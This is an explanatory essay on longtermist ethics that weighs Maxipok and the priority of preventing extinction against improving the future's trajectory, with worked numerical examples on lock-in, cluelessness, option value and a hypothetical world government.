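### Splitting an action's effect in two

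To test Maxipok, *Beyond Existential Risk* compares each action with a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. The comparison needs four quantities:

- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
- P_b is the same probability under the baseline.
- K_x is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and no catastrophe happens.
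- K_b is the same expected value under the baseline.

If a future after a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of the future is P_xK_x with the action and P_bK_b without it. The difference between them is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first part, the action's *existential impact*, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, its *trajectory impact*, comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

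The paper's example is a world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. So P_b is 0.99 and P_x is 1. If the future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, K_b is 100 and K_x is 95.

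- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1.
- The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.
- The total is −4, because the expected value falls from 99 to 95.

The government is still the right choice under maxipok. It would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%, whether the surviving future is worth 100 or 10, because the loss from the controls and the gain from avoiding extinction are both proportional to that value. This threshold assumes that the loss is permanent. If the authoritarian controls lasted for a tenth of the future, and every period mattered equally, the loss would be 0.5 points and the government would be an improvement.

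A single case can't refute a rule of thumb, which only has to work better than the alternatives most of the time. The paper therefore argues against a version of Maxipok that makes a general claim about the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. This version holds that any action with a near-best overall effect must also come close to near-best on existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall effect would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. In the choice between forming the world government and doing nothing, doing nothing is best overall but has no existential impact.

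Whether preventing a replacement counts as existential or trajectory impact depends on how severe the replacement is. Preventing forty systems of temples is trajectory impact. Preventing forty systems in torment is existential impact if the threshold α is 50%, and trajectory impact if it is 90%. Comparing totals makes sense because moving the threshold changes the labels but not the total.

### Catastrophes that are not worth zero

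The two-part formula works only if catastrophes have a value of 0 and the action doesn't change that value. Futures full of suffering have negative value, and some actions could make them milder. A little algebra extends the formula to cover both cases.

Let L_x be the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and a catastrophe happens, and let L_b be the same under the baseline. The expected value with the action is P_xK_x + (1 − P_x)L_x. Subtracting the corresponding sum for the baseline and rearranging gives

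(P_x − P_b)(K_b − L_b) + P_x(K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(L_x − L_b)

In the first part, the gain from avoiding a catastrophe is now the difference in value between a future without one and a future with one. If K_b is 100 and L_b is −50, each percentage point of risk removed is worth 1.5 points instead of 1. The new third part is the gain from making catastrophes less bad. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe that nobody can reduce, but a safeguard would raise L from −50 to −30. The safeguard is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, but it would count for nothing under Maxipok.

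L is an average over different catastrophes, so it can change even when none of them gets better or worse. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 100, a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 10% chance of a future worth −40. L_b is then −20. If people halve the risk of extinction and every future saved this way is worth 100, P rises to 85%. Most of the remaining catastrophe risk is now from the future worth −40, so the average falls to about −26.7.

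- The first part is 0.05 × 120 = +6.
- The second part is 0.
- The third part is 0.15 × (−6.7), or about −1.

The total is +5, which is correct because 5% of futures have improved from 0 to 100. Without the third part, we would have overestimated the benefit.

That example assumed that every future saved from extinction is good, which is rarely a safe assumption. The value of preventing extinction is the average value of the futures that follow, including those in which worse value replaces good. If one in five of the saved futures are the kind worth −40, the gain is 0.04 × 100 − 0.01 × 40 = 3.6 points. If three in four are, the result is 0.0125 × 100 − 0.0375 × 40 = −0.25 points, so preventing extinction makes things slightly worse.

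### Whether surviving civilisations converge

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three defences of Dichotomy. Two of them, that value has an upper limit and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, belong to the theories of value already described. The third is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

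The paper compares this to gravity, where a passing object either escapes a planet or is pulled in. Similarly, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be good enough to achieve 90% eventually, because its members would keep discovering and correcting their mistakes. The temple builders would then be a temporary problem. If they gave up their faith after a hundredth of the available time, the loss from the forty systems of temples would be 0.3 points instead of 30.

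Convergence is most plausible among people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If they are unsure which moral theory is true and share their evidence, their opinions should move closer together. But someone whose basic aim is to honour a particular god, or to help cows rather than chickens, may have no reason to change that aim after learning more facts.

Power can also let people ignore or avoid moral arguments. The paper gives the example of a single immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would automatically motivate him, he could choose never to find out, to keep his original preferences. Less dramatic failures to act on moral beliefs are already common. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of people said animals should have the same rights as humans, although only about 5% were vegetarian.

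Wealth might overcome this weakness of will. Most people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, but they can always do more good, so very rich people might spend nearly everything on moral aims. The paper expresses this as U = f(x) + g(y), where U is a person's overall satisfaction, f(x) is what they get from spending x on themselves, and g(y) is what they get from spending y on moral goods. As spending increases, f rises ever more slowly, while g keeps rising at about the same rate.

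Suppose the value a person gets from spending x units on themselves is the natural logarithm of x, and each unit they spend on moral aims adds only 0.001. They would spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral aims, so someone with a million units would give away 99.9% of them. Even people with a weak preference for doing good could therefore devote most of the resources in space to it.

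This argument predicts how much people will spend on their moral aims, but those aims may not be good. The temple builders could spend 99.9% of their wealth on temples. Some selfish desires are also insatiable, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as a hobby. Others are insatiable only when several people share them. A person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they are, but if a thousand people want this, each has a reason to keep accumulating wealth.

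Convergence remains possible, and a long period of open discussion would make it more likely. But it would have to happen before anyone locked in the alternatives and include the people with the most power.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best civilisations are far better than all the others, different groups may control different parts of space. The value of the whole future could then be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much the best groups control. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that people might influence how much each group controls. Slightly increasing the representation of better moral views when space settlement begins could slightly improve everything that follows, even if it prevented no existential catastrophe.

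But if there are many groups, their differences may average out. Suppose 10,000 groups each get an equal share, and each has an independent 50% chance of using it perfectly or wasting it entirely. The value of the whole future will almost always be between 49 and 51. With extinction at 0, nearly all outcomes fall into two narrow clusters, as Dichotomy requires.

But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can move the clusters. If moral education raised each group's chance of using its share well from 50% to 51%, the expected value of the surviving future would rise from 50 to 51, which is as good as removing two percentage points of extinction risk. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because groups that leave the same planet at about the same time are likely to share some mistakes.

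Uncertainty creates another problem for Dichotomy. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that all futures are worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that they are spread uniformly between those values. Our overall expectation then includes many futures in the middle, so it isn't dichotomous.

The paper acknowledges that this argument is too simple. If the best futures would be worth 10,000 on the theory that supports Dichotomy and only 100 on the other, the first theory would largely determine the decision even if both were equally likely. Someone might argue for such a difference by claiming that civilisations will converge if there are objective moral truths, and that less is at stake if there are none. But objective moral truths wouldn't guarantee convergence, since the dictator could still ignore them.

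Giving a theory more weight because the stakes are larger if it is true also leads to an awkward regress. Someone who favors a theory on which the best goods are a thousand times better than ordinary ones must also consider theories on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless confidence in these theories falls as quickly as the claimed stakes rise, the most extravagant theory always gets the most weight, and the expected value may not be finite.

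Maxipok could still hold under a weaker assumption. Perhaps *most* events that would permanently and predictably worsen the future would remove over 90% of its value, even if a few would remove only 5% or 30%. People could then concentrate on existential catastrophes and seldom go wrong. This assumption is more believable than strict Dichotomy, and the arguments above don't refute it. But they do show that the exceptions would probably be decisions that divide resources among groups or restrict what all later generations can do.

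### Survival without success

Some effective altruists use the term *disappointing future* for one in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never comes close to fulfilling its potential. For example, today's civilisation might continue, with ten billion people living comfortably on Earth and poverty ended, but with wild animals still suffering and no other planet settled.

As in Bostrom's permanent stagnation, most of the loss would be good value that nothing worse replaces. But if people did settle space and took suffering wildlife with them, something bad could replace part of the lost value.

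How such futures compare with extinction depends partly on what civilisations do after being saved from extinction. Suppose extinction, staying on Earth and settling a hundred excellent systems each have a one-third chance, and are worth 0, 1 and 100 points. Settling the hundred systems in every future where people would have stayed on Earth would raise expected value by 33 points. Removing the risk of extinction would raise it by only a third of a point if all the rescued civilisations stayed on Earth, but by about 17 points if half of them settled the hundred systems.

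Early probability estimates mostly concerned catastrophe. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. He therefore either considered disappointing futures very unlikely or counted them as catastrophes.

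In 2020, twelve members of a Facebook group for effective altruists answered a poll about disappointing futures. On average, they gave humanity a 19% chance of achieving its potential and a 39% chance of surviving without a dystopia but falling short of it, which leaves 42% for existential catastrophe. The median estimate for achieving that potential was only 8%. On every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more. With so few respondents and such scattered answers, the poll is a very poor guide to the future.

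Forethought more recently claimed that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but this leaves open how good the locked-in future would be. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill treats the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. People can make the future last longer by helping civilisation survive, or raise its average value by changing civilisation's direction. He also warns that an existential risk of 20% doesn't imply an 80% chance of survival, because humans can survive an existential catastrophe.

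In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to a future worth 10, so the expected value is 8. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would instead raise it to 80, a gain of 72, which is 36 times as large.

These figures show how much room there is for improvement if his assumptions are right. Because the expected value is a product, increasing either number by the same proportion does the same good. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth as much as raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 10.125. The choice between them depends on which would take less effort, which these figures don't show.

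### Whether survival is good in expectation

MacAskill's illustration assumes that surviving futures are better than extinction on average. The main argument for this is that people usually aim at things they consider good, and future civilisations will probably have far more power to get what they want. Their aims might match what we would value after careful reflection, be unrelated to it, or be its opposite. Cruelty, revenge and threats lead people to cause suffering on purpose, but few want suffering for its own sake, so deliberate effort should create much more good than bad.

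Opponents reply that most of the suffering people cause is not their aim. Farmers who confine animals want cheap meat, and the animals' suffering is a side effect. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce human-caused suffering would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. Future people might treat digital workers the same way, especially if the workers were selected for productivity and then used in harsher conditions than their designers intended.

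If value is fragile, good may be harder to produce than bad, because pain can be terrible on its own. People who try to build a good future and narrowly miss could therefore create little of the complicated good they wanted and a great deal of suffering.

Extending present trends isn't a good way to settle the matter either, because the answer depends on how much small animals count. In a rough model built by supporters of reducing extinction risk, humans and animals spread through space together. That future is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, because happy humans outweigh suffering wildlife. If each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, the wildlife outweighs the humans and the future is bad.

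Views that give suffering extra weight strengthen the case against survival. One argument for these views starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that a world of flawless lives is worse than a world with an even larger population in torment, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

Even on such views, extinction could be worse than survival if aliens settled space in our absence. Suppose human settlement would be bad, alien settlement would be k times as bad, and aliens would arrive with probability p if humans went extinct. Extinction is then worse if p × k is greater than 1. If p is 50%, alien settlement would have to be more than twice as bad as human settlement. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and we know of no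 other technological species to compare humans with.

Humans might also relieve suffering that would otherwise continue, on Earth or elsewhere. Supporters have estimated that future people will devote forty times as many resources to altruistic aims as to the opposite. Opponents think no ratio above ten to one can be justified. At ten to one, the supporters' other assumptions imply that humans would cause more suffering than they relieve.

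### Ignorance about the far future

Nicholas Kruus (2025) goes further in *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and argues that we may have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad. Like Tarsney, he points to the poor record of long-range forecasts, and adds that even population and climate projections rarely extend much beyond a century. He also draws on Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it.

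Under what Kruus calls *strong* axiological cluelessness, our ignorance is complete, and every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart. Good and bad futures are therefore equally likely, and the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive today, but it would not have the enormous additional value that usually makes it a priority.

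He applies this to a published estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of biological catastrophes by 1% of its current level. The estimate assumes that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life. On five of its six variants, the programme costs less than $100 per year of life saved, and $100 is about what highly effective health charities spend to save a year of life. If only the eight billion people alive now count, at fifty years each, the loss falls to 4 × 10¹¹ years, which is 25,000 times smaller. The programme then saves years of life at a lower cost than the charities on only one variant.

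Under *weak* cluelessness, we know a little about whether the future will be mostly good or mostly bad. Kruus calculates that a 50.1% chance of a mostly good future, against 49.9% for a mostly bad one, is enough to make the programme better than the charities on four of the six variants. Such a small difference is enough because the stakes are so large. If good and bad futures are on average about half as extreme as they could be, the expected gain is roughly 0.002 × ½ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ years, which is twenty-five times the amount at stake for people alive today.

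He concludes that the case for reducing this risk is fairly robust unless we are completely clueless, although if future populations were smaller, the odds of a mostly good future would have to be much higher. But by the same arithmetic, if the chance of a mostly good future were 49.9%, the expected *loss* from survival would be about 10¹³ years, far more than the benefit to people alive today. Nobody can measure the odds to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the conclusion depends on whether we have any reason to think a good future is more or less likely than a bad one. People generally try to create good rather than bad, which is a reason to think utopias are more likely than dystopias, but unintended suffering is a reason to think the opposite.

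Someone who is convinced that survival is good on average might still hesitate because of the worst cases. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that morality doesn't require us to maximise expected value, and that we should give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 50 and a 20% chance of one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40 − 20 = 20, which is better than extinction. One risk-averse rule starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of its probability. That gives −100 + 0.64 × 150 = −4, which is worse than extinction.

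None of this would justify trying to cause extinction, and people who doubt that survival is good have strong reasons of their own not to try. Such attempts would probably cause disasters short of extinction, which might leave a more brutal civilisation behind, and they would discredit the effort to reduce suffering. They would also betray everyone with different values, based on a moral theory that could be wrong. People with these doubts can instead work on making any surviving future less bad. That is worthwhile whether the average surviving future is worth 50 or −50, while lengthening the future is good only if its average value is positive.

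### Option value

People who are unsure whether survival is good may prefer to keep the choice open. Descendants who know more about consciousness, ethics and the universe could decide whether to settle space, and how. Extinction would rule out that choice. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later *option value*.

Suppose a surviving civilisation is equally likely to have a future worth 100 or −100. If nobody can change the outcome, survival has an expected value of 0. If the civilisation would always recognise the bad future in time and choose an outcome worth 0 instead, its expected value is 50. It could do this without choosing extinction, by freeing its digital workers or staying out of space.

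The weakness of the argument is that the people in charge of a bad future are often the ones who made it bad. A cruel dictator won't use the option, and neither will a society that has never asked whether its workers can suffer. If those in charge would change course in only one bad future out of five, the option loses most of its value, and survival is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 10.

*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* identifies further assumptions behind this reasoning. Our descendants would have to reach the correct verdict, and protecting them would have to do more good if survival proved good than harm if it proved bad. The post argues that anyone who accepts these assumptions must rely on judgement calls about the far future, which option value was supposed to let us postpone.

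Option value also counts against anything that permanently narrows later generations' choices. The world government in the bioweapons case preserves the possibility of a future but closes off many of the better futures. Option value is therefore a reason to prevent both lock-in and extinction, but we can't rank one above the other on that basis alone.

### When to put extinction first

The strongest practical reason to work on preventing extinction first is that almost everyone opposes extinction. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the contributor OscarD suggests that this work is more tractable because it attracts a broader coalition, while work on changing values is more neglected. MacAskill agrees with this framing. Rival governments might cooperate to prevent a plague that would kill their own citizens, but they are much less likely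 to agree on which values should guide the long-term future.

The size of the coalition behind a cause can be a reason for or against working on it. Governments that already want to prevent extinction may fund the best projects themselves, so an additional donor might achieve more by working on something they ignore. But a small group that tries to improve humanity's values may be wrong about what counts as an improvement, and could cause the inferior replacement it meant to prevent. Reducing the risk of a plague doesn't require anyone to win a moral argument first.

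Extinction is also permanent, whereas a disappointing society might still improve, and its members would know more about its problems than we do. If they want a better future and have the power to create one, our help may add little. This favours preventing extinction now and leaving improvements to them, unless an early decision is about to take that power away. The deaths of eight billion people are another reason to prevent extinction, and this reason doesn't depend on any forecast about star systems.

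Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, accepts that reducing existential risk is as valuable as ever in absolute terms, but argues that people should also consider other projects. Some of these would postpone irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space. Others would improve the decisions by spreading power more widely, or by encouraging moral discussion before anyone settles the legal rights of digital beings.

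Preventing extinction comes first when the danger is large and close and averting it wouldn't damage the future. An asteroid on course for Earth is a clear case, since deflecting it wouldn't harm later generations. The case for the world government is less clear, because its protection comes with permanent control.

Sometimes people can get the protection without the lasting damage. Major treaties can include a clause that makes them lapse unless later generations renew them, and the world government's founders could include one too. If there were a 90% chance that the government would dissolve once the danger from bioweapons had passed, and a brief period of authoritarian rule did almost no long-term harm, the expected loss would fall from 5 points to 0.5. The government would then be worth +1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The clause would need at least an 80% chance of working for the government to be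 no worse than having none, and a government strong enough to stop every terrorist might also be strong enough to ignore the clause.
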